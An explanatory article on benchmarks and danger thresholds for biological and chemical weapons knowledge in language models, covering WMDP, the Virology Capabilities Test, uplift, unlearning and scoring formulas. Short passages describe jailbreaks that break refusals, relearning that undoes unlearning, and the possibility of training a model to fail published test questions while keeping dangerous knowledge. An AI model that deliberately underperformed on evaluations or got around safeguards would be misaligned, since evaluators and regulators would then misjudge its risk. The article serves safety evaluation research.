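# Government-sponsored benchmarks and danger thresholds for language models on biological and chemical weapons

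## What a weapons-knowledge benchmark measures and what a danger threshold is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from scientific papers, books and online discussions, and some of what they learn bears on biological and chemical weapons. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and research groups have been writing tests to measure this knowledge. The tests are meant to inform decisions about whether a new model knows too much about biology and chemistry to be released safely. A weapons-knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. A danger threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a company must hold a model back or give it stronger safeguards.

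A weapons-knowledge benchmark and a danger threshold are of little use without each other. Nobody can base a decision on a score of 80% until someone has said what that score means, and nobody can apply a rule against dangerous models without a way to identify them.

### One harmless question

Much of the official vocabulary comes from *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the US government's AI testing centre. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The draft's terms are easier to follow with an example, such as a question any biology student might ask.

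PCR (the polymerase chain reaction) copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to show up as a band on a gel. Careful workers also run a control tube that holds every ingredient except the template, the DNA they want to copy. No band should appear in the control's lane. If one does, at the same size as in the real samples, stray DNA has most likely got into one of the reagents.

Several hundred questions of this kind, with an answer key, make a benchmark. If the PCR question comes with four options and three are implausible, a model can find the right one by elimination, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends plausible wrong answers and a small comparison with open-ended versions. Open-ended questions are closer to how people use a chatbot, but an expert or another model has to grade the replies against a rubric, and a model grader may add errors of its own.

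An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions, and it depends heavily on those conditions. A molecular biologist with half a minute, no internet and no incentive will do worse on the PCR question than the same biologist with an afternoon, a search engine and a bonus for right answers. The institute suggests that evaluators give their experts proper incentives and the tools they would normally use, and that they publish who the experts were and how long they had. Without those details, a claim that a model beats the experts is hard to interpret.

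A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get its best performance through prompts, tools or repeated attempts. In joint pilot studies, the US and UK institutes found that models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks once they could run Python and bioinformatics software. A low score after one plain prompt may therefore reflect the prompt rather than the model's ability. Attackers may also have more time than evaluators, and users keep finding better methods after release, so the institute asks evaluators to allow for this when interpreting their results.

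The PCR answer is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. It helps a hospital laboratory, a student and, in principle, somebody with bad intentions who has the same contaminated reagent. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report of 2026, that the knowledge behind a weapon is also the knowledge behind a vaccine or an antidote. The U.S. AI Safety Institute separates capabilities into three groups: those with hardly any legitimate use, those with important uses and serious potential for harm, and the large remainder where misuse is possible but minor. A company that removed everything in the last group would mostly deprive biologists of help.

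Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving information it could otherwise provide. Good safeguards would let the model answer the PCR question.

Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with other sources, such as the internet alone. If nine students in ten trace the contamination with a search engine, and nine in ten trace it with a chatbot, the chatbot has given no uplift, however well it scored on the quiz. Measured uplift therefore depends on what the model is compared with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability, which measures help against the tools available in 2021. Under the US guidance, developers instead count existing models among the alternatives an attacker already has. Each new model could then add a little to the one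 before it, and never look alarming, while the total help available grew large. Comparing against a fixed year avoids this problem, but it counts help that rival models already provide as uplift from the new one.

### What a model knows, what it will say, and what people do with it

An evaluator can do quite different things with the PCR question, and public discussion of AI and weapons often runs them together.

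One purpose of a weapons-knowledge benchmark is to measure a model's knowledge, meaning its ability to give the right answer when nothing prevents it. Evaluators therefore prefer to test with the safeguards off. Otherwise, refusals are scored as mistakes and make a well-guarded model appear less knowledgeable than it is.

Evaluators may also want to find out what an ordinary user can get from the model with the safeguards on. To do this, they count refusals or hire a red team, a group of people who try to get past the protections. This takes separate skills and methods, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated evaluations, deliberately leaves it out, including refusal tests that a computer could run.

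An uplift study measures how much more people can do with a model than without it. For example, researchers might give two groups of novices a contaminated PCR to fix and a search engine, give one group the model as well, and count how many people in each group get a clean control.

A model can score very well on a knowledge test and still give users almost none of that knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went within a year from below an expert baseline to comfortably above it on a test of virology troubleshooting. Anthropic also runs classifiers on the Claude Opus 4 models. These are programs that read questions and answers and block a narrow class of harmful content, which the model knows but users should not get. The post does not report how often the classifiers catch what they should. The gap between what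 a model knows and what users get is even clearer with Anthropic's leading model, Fable, which according to The Irish Times passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. A biology quiz given to Fable through the public service would therefore largely test Opus 4.8.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report that tested a range of models in 2025, found most of them above its threshold for dual-use biological knowledge and judged their safeguards insufficient. Together, these results are more worrying than the knowledge scores alone would be.

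Benchmarks measure knowledge that a model's safeguards are meant to hide because those safeguards may fail. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls current safeguards often brittle, and notes that a model trained to decline a request will often comply if the user rewords it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, also loses most of its ability to withdraw the model. The knowledge score is an estimate of what is at stake if the safeguards fail. For that reason, the official definition of a dual-use foundation model covers a model with dangerous abilities even when its maker supplies it with safeguards.

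Uplift can also differ from knowledge. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from a Washington think tank, compares two results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial with 153 participants in a wet lab, where people work with physical materials, researchers found no significant effect of AI on finishing a multi-step task. The results are compatible because the tasks differed, and finding no significant effect does not show that there was no effect. But a government that saw only the protocol study would get a very different impression of how much AI helps than one that saw both.

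Ideally, every model would go through a wet-lab trial, but these trials are slow and expensive. The U.S. AI Safety Institute offers a shortcut that compares a new model with one already tested in the laboratory. If researchers know from a trial how much model A helps people, and model B scores well below A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, a developer might conclude that B poses a manageable risk. This is a sensible use of a cheap test, but it doesn't help much when B scores above A, as new frontier models usually do. The developer then learns that A's laboratory result doesn't cover B, but can't tell from the scores how much B would help people.

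### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Danger thresholds can be capability thresholds or risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) defines capability thresholds as model capabilities, set in advance, at which a company needs additional safety measures. An example would be answering laboratory troubleshooting questions better than specialists do. A risk threshold is defined by how likely and how large the harm is, such as more than a stated number of additional expected deaths a year.

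Anterola and colleagues write the second idea as a product. For each route to harm,

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from a success. The risk that AI adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. A knowledge benchmark bears mainly on P, and only on part of it, because an attack is a chain of stages and P is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the ones before.

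As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chain has five stages. Two depend on information, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. The other three depend on materials or hands-on skill, and the novice has a 10% chance of completing each. The novice's overall chance is 1 in 4,000. A perfect adviser who made both information stages certain would raise it to 1 in 1,000, which is four times as high but still small. An expert team with a 90% chance at each stage has about a 59% chance overall, and the same adviser would raise it to about 73%. The novice's chance rises by a much larger ratio, but the expert team's rises by well over a hundred times as much in absolute terms. Which increase matters more depends on N, the number of novices and of expert teams who would ever try, and no benchmark includes that number.

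The calculation is reassuring only as long as the physical stages stay hard. Anterola and colleagues argue that design software and laboratory automation are already making them easier. They also point out that some stages can be completed in more than one way, so multiplying the chances of success for a single route through each stage underestimates the overall chance.

Koessler and colleagues accept that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend capability thresholds because capability is easier to evaluate. This defence is strong in biology because there is little data for estimating risk. Cyber attacks produce breach reports and loss figures, whereas successful sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate at effectively zero. They tried to derive a numerical floor for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was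 too thin.

Some companies define their thresholds by capability and others by risk. OpenAI's "High" level concerns what the model can do for a novice. Google DeepMind's level requires uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which a test score doesn't measure. In a definition that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, Anthropic names a level of capability and treats it as the signal that risk has risen and that safeguards must follow. An expert still has to judge how much risk a given level of capability implies, and most of the later problems with scores arise at that step.

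### How governments came into it

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small sealed container into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing of the White House. According to the think tank RAND, it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opened with the same scene. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* seems to describe the origin of the same container. It reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had questioned ChatGPT and packed the tubes, and that a colleague took them to the meeting.

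The demonstration was striking, but it was a poor measurement. The man asking the questions was a specialist, able to tell a good answer from a bad one. None of these accounts mentions a comparison with a search engine, and the ingredients stayed in separate tubes. Casagrande did have broader grounds for concern, because he and his team at the firm Gryphon Scientific had evaluated Claude and other models, which he told Semafor were "a lot more capable than I thought". But the officials in the room had no scale for judging what they had seen.

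That July, several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, recorded in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to test new models, partly with outside experts, and to look closely at how a system might lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. They set no passing score and specified no result that would require a company to withhold a model.

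Governments have three decent reasons to test language models themselves rather than leave testing to each company. First, officials have access to classified and sensitive information about weapons programmes, past incidents and the people who might try again. Anthropic concedes that governments know more than it does about these people's plans and intentions. Second, a public body can give every company's models the same test, whereas companies often rely on private tests whose results outsiders cannot check, as Anterola and colleagues complain. Third, a government does not sell models, so it loses no revenue when a result is bad. The US testing centre now coordinates other agencies and assesses models for dual-use abilities in biology, chemistry and cyber, according to NIST (2026).

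The argument from expertise holds only while the government employs the experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had removed the entire staff of its pandemic preparedness office, which it revived when Ebola spread in Africa, and that a health security unit at the National Security Council had also closed. A government is also not wholly impartial, since it may want its own country's companies to win and it buys their products.

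### Four demands on a test

A test meant to inform a release decision has to be relevant to real attacks, valid, secret and useful for making that decision.

A benchmark question is more relevant the closer it comes to what an attacker would need. A full test in biology would require someone to make a real weapon, as Steph Guerra of RAND pointed out in The Irish Times, so evaluators use substitutes. These include work on a harmless organism with similar technical properties, a single difficult stage of making a weapon, and proxy questions, which are safe to ask but whose answers evaluators expect to track dangerous knowledge. The PCR question is a distant proxy at best. An attack is much harder than answering it, so a model's failure would be somewhat reassuring, but a correct answer is almost no evidence that the model could help an attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that leading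 models already match human experts on many of these easier tasks.

A benchmark is valid if its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Answer options that are easy to eliminate, weak elicitation and careless grading all reduce validity. Contamination, where test questions or answers have reached a model's training data, also reduces it, because the model may have memorised the answer about stray DNA without being able to trace a fault in any other experiment.

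The most relevant questions should not be published, because a good set of them, with answers, would help an attacker. Published questions can also end up in models' training data and contaminate later tests. The institute recommends that evaluators publish their general methods but keep detailed scenarios, information on particular pathogens and some risk estimates within a limited group. Outsiders then have to take the validity of the unpublished material largely on trust.

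Even a relevant, valid and well-guarded test may not give an official a result to act on. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that thresholds should lead several evaluators with the same resources to the same verdict on the same model, and this standard suits tests as well. The result must also arrive before the model is released, and someone must have decided beforehand what to do in response. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reasonably advises developers to err on the side of caution when results conflict, but that advice doesn't specify how many bad results out of how many tests should stop a release.

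## WMDP: a public question set built from harmless stand-ins

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, was the first widely used public set of questions on weapons-related knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues presented it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (March 2024) as a response to the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for research into whether AI could help people make such weapons. Governments and AI companies were already writing their own tests, but they kept them private, and each test covered only a few routes to a weapon. Outside researchers therefore could neither check the tests nor use them to find out whether a safeguard worked.

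The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made the set with Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*. Staff of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio also took part, as did Kevin Esvelt, the geneticist whose test tubes had reached the White House complex in 2023. The center's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* lists 4,157 questions. A revision cut that to 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. Each question has four answer options. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 a question.

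### Writing around a hazard

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They began with threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed. In biology, the threat model runs from a first idea through design, building and testing to release, and the writers looked for what an attacker would have to know along the way. For the release stage, they relied mostly on the published history of biological weapons and deliberately added little else.

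Li and colleagues sort knowledge by how dangerous it is. Textbook biology, such as what mitochondria do, is harmless, and a model should keep it. Instructions for making a weapon are too dangerous to publish. WMDP covers the expert knowledge in between, much of it advanced virology that anyone can find in journals.

Suppose a dairy keeps its method for a blue cheese secret, and an evaluator wants to test whether a model knows the method without revealing it in the questions. The evaluator could ask how to keep a starter culture alive, which a cheesemaker has to know before starting. Other questions could cover a similar cheese whose recipe is public, or a single part of the process, such as salting. Li and colleagues call these three types of knowledge precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge.

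A model that fails all of these questions almost certainly doesn't know the secret method, but passing them doesn't show that it does. Li and colleagues likewise take a low WMDP score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to put what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They suggest that a model above some score could be examined more fully, for instance by biosecurity experts, but they don't say what that score should be.

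At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and the project dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists judged how sensitive each question in those subjects was. Outside lawyers helped to assess the set against US export controls. In biology, 122 questions failed these checks.

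The chemistry part is a weaker measure. In the first edition it had 412 questions, 130 of which tested general knowledge of the materials concerned. Several of the more specific topics had about 20 questions or fewer, so a single answer could move a topic's score by about five percentage points or more. The overall chemistry score is usable, but the topic scores would be mostly noise.

### Does the stand-in track the hazard?

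Li and colleagues used the 122 rejected biology questions to test whether WMDP is a good stand-in. If it is, a model's score on the public questions should be close to its score on these private, more dangerous ones. They tested two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after trying to remove hazardous knowledge from them, and the two scores were similar in each case.

This is some evidence, but it comes from only two models and one removal method. With 122 questions, a score near 65% has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so there could be a fair-sized gap between results described as "similar". The same project also produced both sets from the same threat models and in the same format, so a model that is good at that kind of question will do well on both.

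The models' general ability could also explain the match. Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and OpenAI's GPT-4 score 65.5%, 76.3% and 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions. They rank in the same order on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to weapons that covers dozens of school and university subjects, with scores of 58.5%, 72.9% and 83.4%.

A model's knowledge of harmless topics near a hazard should track its knowledge of the hazard itself when it learns both from the same texts. A model trained on more virology papers, for example, will tend to know more of both. The link is weaker where the hazardous knowledge is unpublished or consists of laboratory skill. It can break completely when a developer interferes with only one of the two. If a developer deletes only the documents that describe the hazard from the training data, the model will still answer the questions about related harmless topics. A developer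 could also train a model to fail the 1,273 published questions while leaving its dangerous knowledge intact.

An independent researcher has proposed moving the questions even further from the hazard, in a quantitative "report card" for language models. Most questions would concern benign relatives of listed pathogens, such as *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that farmers widely use as a pesticide. It is very hard to tell apart from the bacterium that causes anthrax, but only the anthrax bacterium appears on export-control lists. Questions about *B. thuringiensis* wouldn't reveal how to make a weapon if they leaked, and models would be less likely to refuse to answer them. But it lacks the properties that make the anthrax bacterium dangerous, so the questions can't cover those properties.

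The researcher estimated the size of the job from the lists of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls among governments. Its list of human and animal pathogens has 58 viruses, 22 bacteria and 2 fungi, and a separate warning list adds 5 bacteria and 2 fungi, making 89 in all. The proposal sketches about a dozen topics for a bacterium, such as growth conditions and disinfection. If every pathogen had twelve, the grid of pathogens and topics would have 1,068 cells. The plan was to write about 100 examples by hand, have a language model turn them into 1,000 to 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and get people to check the answers. That is about one to nine questions per cell, which is little evidence for any claim about a single pathogen. This method would be much cheaper than WMDP's $50 a question, but a model can write good questions only about what it has learned, so the test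 would have the same gaps as the model.

The proposal's best idea is to give each model two scores. One would measure its technical capability without safeguards, and the other would measure how well its safeguards work on topics with few civilian uses.

### Guesses, giveaways and leaked answers

A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on a four-option test. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, then

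raw score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25,

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (raw score − 0.25) / 0.75.

A raw score of 85% therefore becomes (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 80%. On the first edition, GPT-4's 81.6% in biology becomes 75.5%, and its 59.7% in chemistry becomes about 46%. The correction keeps scores in the same order but widens the gaps between them, so the gap between GPT-4's biology and chemistry scores grows from 22 points to 29.

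The formula assumes that a model guesses at random among all four options when it doesn't know the answer. If it can rule out two of them as implausible, it guesses right half the time, and a raw score of 85% means it knows only 70% of the answers. One way to look for such giveaways is to show the model the options without the question. If it still scores clearly above 25%, it is using something other than the intended knowledge, such as the length or phrasing of the options.

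Li and colleagues also warn that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably read in training. A model that has memorised a sentence may do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands the idea. They published no expert baseline, so it is hard to tell whether a working virologist would score above or below 81.6%.

Releasing the questions with their answer key added the risk of contamination, in which a model is trained on the test itself. This is worse than training on the original paper, because the model may learn only that the answer is C and not the underlying fact. Li and colleagues suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training data ends.

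Contamination, where a model has trained on a test's answers, makes the developer look better on most benchmarks. On WMDP it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake for a release decision. It still makes comparisons unreliable, because an older model that never saw the answers will look harmless next to a newer one that did. The biology questions could do little to distinguish strong models anyway, since GPT-4 already scored above 80% when the set was released.

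### Testing whether a developer can remove knowledge

From the start, WMDP was also meant to test unlearning, the attempt to delete a body of knowledge from a model after training. If unlearning works, a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't get that knowledge from it.

The first edition came with a method called CUT. It starts from the fact that a model turns any text into long lists of numbers, its internal activations. Li and colleagues prompt the model once as a novice in a hazardous subject and once as an expert, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result, *h*, points from expertise towards ignorance. They then adjust the model so as to minimise

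loss = ‖new(x) − (old(x) + *c*·*h*)‖² + α‖new(y) − old(y)‖².

Here x is text on the hazardous subject, y is ordinary text from Wikipedia, and "old" and "new" are the activations before and after the adjustment. The first term pushes the model towards the novice on hazardous text, and *c* sets how far. The second term keeps the model unchanged on everything else, and α sets the weight of that term.

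| Model | WMDP biology, raw | WMDP biology, guessing removed | MMLU virology | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 5.7% | 22.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 68.4% | 56.6% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 7.9% | 27.7% | 69.0% |

The method removed nearly all the measured knowledge and left most general knowledge intact. But both models also dropped to about the level of guessing in the virology column, which covers ordinary exam questions of the kind a medical student might face. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users, such as virologists, access to the original model. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the safety gain would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

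The WMDP paper also tested whether the model still held knowledge that it no longer showed. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers off the internal activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that broke the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps produced gibberish from the altered model after 2,500 steps, though it was tried on just one prompt in biology and one in cybersecurity. However, further training brought the lost knowledge back in a test on cybersecurity. This kind of unlearning may therefore help a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

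Researchers still use WMDP in this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a newer unlearning method on two small models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B. It reports that the method lowers scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions more than RMU, the method in the revised version of Li and colleagues' paper, and preserves general knowledge slightly better. The comparison between methods is fair, but it provides little evidence about whether unlearning would work on the far larger models that worry governments.

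### What a low score can mean

A model may score poorly on WMDP because it never learned the material, because someone removed that knowledge, or because it refuses to give answers it could produce. A model that never learned the material needs no special safeguards for it. One whose knowledge was removed needs safeguards if its weights are public, and one that merely refuses is safe only as long as its refusals hold.

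Li and colleagues avoid refusals by never having the model write a reply. Their software compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as its answer. Evaluators of commercial models often see only the finished text, and if they mark refusals as wrong, the score becomes hard to interpret. If a model that would otherwise score 85% refuses half the questions at random, its raw score is 42.5%, or 23% after the correction for guessing. A model that knows 23% of the answers and guesses the rest would get the same score.

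A raw score well below 25% is easier to interpret because ignorance alone leaves a model near 25%. A score of 5% therefore points to refusals or deliberate wrong answers. At higher scores, evaluators have to count refusals separately, which is why the report card had two scores. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* instead combines hazardous knowledge and the tendency to refuse into one task with one risk rating in its summary, so readers can't tell which of the two produced the rating.

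A low WMDP score may also mean that unlearning has damaged the model's general abilities. One rival unlearning method that Li and colleagues tried lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score by only six points, but cut its rating on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.00. Without a general test alongside WMDP, some of that damage would look like successful unlearning.

Refusal rates measure how a model behaves as released, but not how much it knows. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a large model with public weights, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. Because anyone can retrain a model with public weights to remove its refusals, how much Beam knows when it does answer is more important than how often it refuses.

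### For and against publishing the questions

The main argument for an open question set is that anyone can check it. A chemist can dispute an answer, and a university group with one small model can run the same test as a large company. Unlearning research depends on this, since two groups can't compare methods on questions that only one of them has seen. Outsiders can also challenge a company's claim about its own model, at least when they can run the model themselves.

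Li and colleagues concede that WMDP could serve attackers as a roadmap. An attacker can learn something even from a harmless question, because its inclusion in a collection about weapons shows that someone with expertise thought it relevant. The checks for sensitive material reduce that risk, but they also make the benchmark less relevant by removing the questions closest to a real attack. Because the questions are public, a developer who wants a low score also knows exactly which ones the model has to fail.

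The benefits of openness seem clearly larger than the drawbacks for comparing unlearning methods. A release decision, however, requires at least a private set alongside the public one, because the developer has a stake in the result. The 122 withheld questions could serve as that private set. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination would be the likely reason, and if it did much worse, the developer might have trained it to fail the published set. But with only 122 private questions and scores around 80%, the gap would have to reach seven or eight points to stand out from chance. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 320 private questions.

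## The Virology Capabilities Test: private questions scored against experts

WMDP had no expert baseline, and its biology questions were too easy to separate strong models. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a private set of 322 questions, and virologists get most of them wrong. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that had worked on WMDP, and the Center for AI Safety presented the test in April 2025. Each question describes a virology lab experiment that failed or gave an ambiguous result, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

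OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they answered only questions in their own specialties. In written testimony to the US Congress in December 2025, Pannu (2025) cited the test as evidence that some language models "now outperform expert virologists". That is a fair summary of the scores, but how well the scores reflect what models and virologists can do depends on how SecureBio chose the questions, marked the answers and tested the experts.

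### Questions from the bench

SecureBio wanted to measure tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn at the bench. As SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains, it recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, partly by talking to them at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting. On average they had almost six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions from problems in their own laboratories. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57.)

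Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and the writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts who could use a search engine and removed the ones they could answer. These two steps left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image, because troubleshooting in a laboratory often starts with looking at cells or a gel.

The filter to exclude easily searchable questions seems to have worked. In a later trial, novices using only the internet averaged 5.1% on a sample of VCT questions, compared with 22.2% for experts.

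The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and some closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Laboratories routinely use all the remaining methods for beneficial research, and SecureBio says the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is. VCT is therefore a proxy, like WMDP, though much closer to what someone would need to know in a laboratory.

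SecureBio told prospective question writers that its main audience was government agencies and other organisations that oversee AI. It said it would restrict access to the questions and keep them from companies that develop models. It also told writers not to draft with language models, because anything typed into a chatbot might end up in training data. By 2026 the separation from developers had loosened. Reflection AI ran a revised edition of VCT and several of its successors on its own model, so at least one developer has had access to the questions.

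### Every correct statement and no wrong one

VCT works with written answers or with a list of statements, and the published scores mostly come from the list. The contaminated PCR can serve as a harmless example. The control tube without template shows a band of the same size as the real samples, and the candidate has to pick out every correct statement:

- One of the reagents may contain stray DNA.
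- The bands in the real samples prove that those samples contain the target.
- Repeating the control with fresh water would help to locate the fault.
- The band shows that the primers have failed.
- Opening finished PCR tubes near the bench where the reactions are set up could explain the band.

The first, third and fifth statements are correct. A candidate who picks only the first and third gets nothing, and so does one who picks all five. Reflection AI writes the rule as

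accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ],

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question *i*, Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selected, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they don't.

Blind guessing rarely succeeds under this rule. A question with five statements has 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, or 31 if at least one statement must be correct, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option question. VCT's questions have between four and ten statements, so the chance ranges from 1 in 15 to 1 in 1,023. VCT scores therefore need hardly any correction for guessing, unlike WMDP scores.

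The rule also makes modest differences in knowledge look large. Suppose a question has seven statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.81⁷, or about 23%. For a model that is right on 89% of statements, it is 44%. These hypothetical scores are close to the real scores of the experts and o3, so a model that scores twice as high as the experts may be only eight percentage points better on each statement. The experts' average of 22.1% is compatible with judging most statements correctly.

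Marking this strictly is defensible because one wrong decision can ruin an experiment. But a person in a laboratory can try again after a failure, which makes partial knowledge very useful. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also reports a milder measure, which counts how many statements one would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. Reporting that number for models and experts next to every headline score would be useful.

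Strict marking also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong on 3% of statements, a perfect virologist would score about 81% on questions with seven statements, since 0.97⁷ is 0.81. Nobody has published VCT's error rate, but SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the experts' key. The practical maximum score may therefore be well below 100%, and a model that scores 52% could be closer to it than it appears. The revised edition of July 2026 has 279 questions.

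Formatting can lower a model's score. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring software then treated clear selections as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring.

### What "better than experts" means here

The experts had not seen the questions before. According to Zhang et al., the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. At that pace, the whole test would take one person 80 to 161 hours, so each expert answered a subset that SecureBio had matched to their self-reported specialties. SecureBio then compared each model with each expert on the questions in that expert's subset.

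On these matched subsets, o3 beat 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% on the full test and ranked in the 81st percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, scored 33.6% and ranked in the 75th. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to pass the median expert, so the public had access to such a model for over a year before anyone published the comparison. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the results, reasonably cites the delay as a reason for more rigorous testing before release.

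In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. The later version scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored all the experts. SecureBio reports a margin of ±0.3 points, which seems to measure variation between repeated runs of the same questions. The test has 322 questions, so the uncertainty about how the model would score on similar questions is larger, about five or six points either way.

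The ban on asking colleagues matters a great deal. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account remembers showing pictures of cells and gels to several colleagues for advice during a PhD, and says VCT simulates exactly this experience. But the experts in the baseline had to work alone, and SecureBio marked them against an answer that a few virologists had agreed on together. SecureBio's explanation is that models have absorbed the views of hundreds of specialists from papers, patents and online forums, and so are good at finding the consensus that an individual often misses.

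A group of experts would be a more natural comparison for a model like that. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how a group performs on VCT. Whether models are compared with an individual or a group also matters for forecasts that link this test to the risk of an attack.

Relying on consensus raises a further doubt, because experts can agree and be wrong. The questions came from real experiments, which helps, but SecureBio checked the answers by peer review rather than in the laboratory. A virologist whose laboratory successfully uses different methods would lose marks.

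Much of the work is also done before the model sees a question, because somebody has already noticed that the experiment went wrong, picked the relevant details and taken a usable picture. SecureBio accepts that asking such a detailed question takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same chatbots can get a beginner far enough to run into these problems. That is plausible, but only a trial with real beginners can show whether it is true.

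The comparison supports the conclusion that a model can beat a specialist at picking the statements other specialists would endorse, when the specialist has half an hour, a search engine and nobody to ask. This is a much narrower claim than that the model is a better virologist. The ability is still worrying, because a person working in secret also has nobody to ask.

### The successors to VCT

SecureBio has built several other tests, and evaluators now often report them together. Three of them are sets of questions, like VCT. The table gives SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 and the best result among the 13 models with public weights that Reflection AI compared. The expert averages for the two multi-select successors come from Zhang and colleagues.

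| Test | Questions | Expert average | GPT-5.5 | Best model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, full set with images | 322 | 22.1% | 52.0% | – |
| VCT, revised, text-only part | 107 | 21.1% | – | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 200 | 32.5% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 100 | 31.0% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology (WCB) | 96 | below 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

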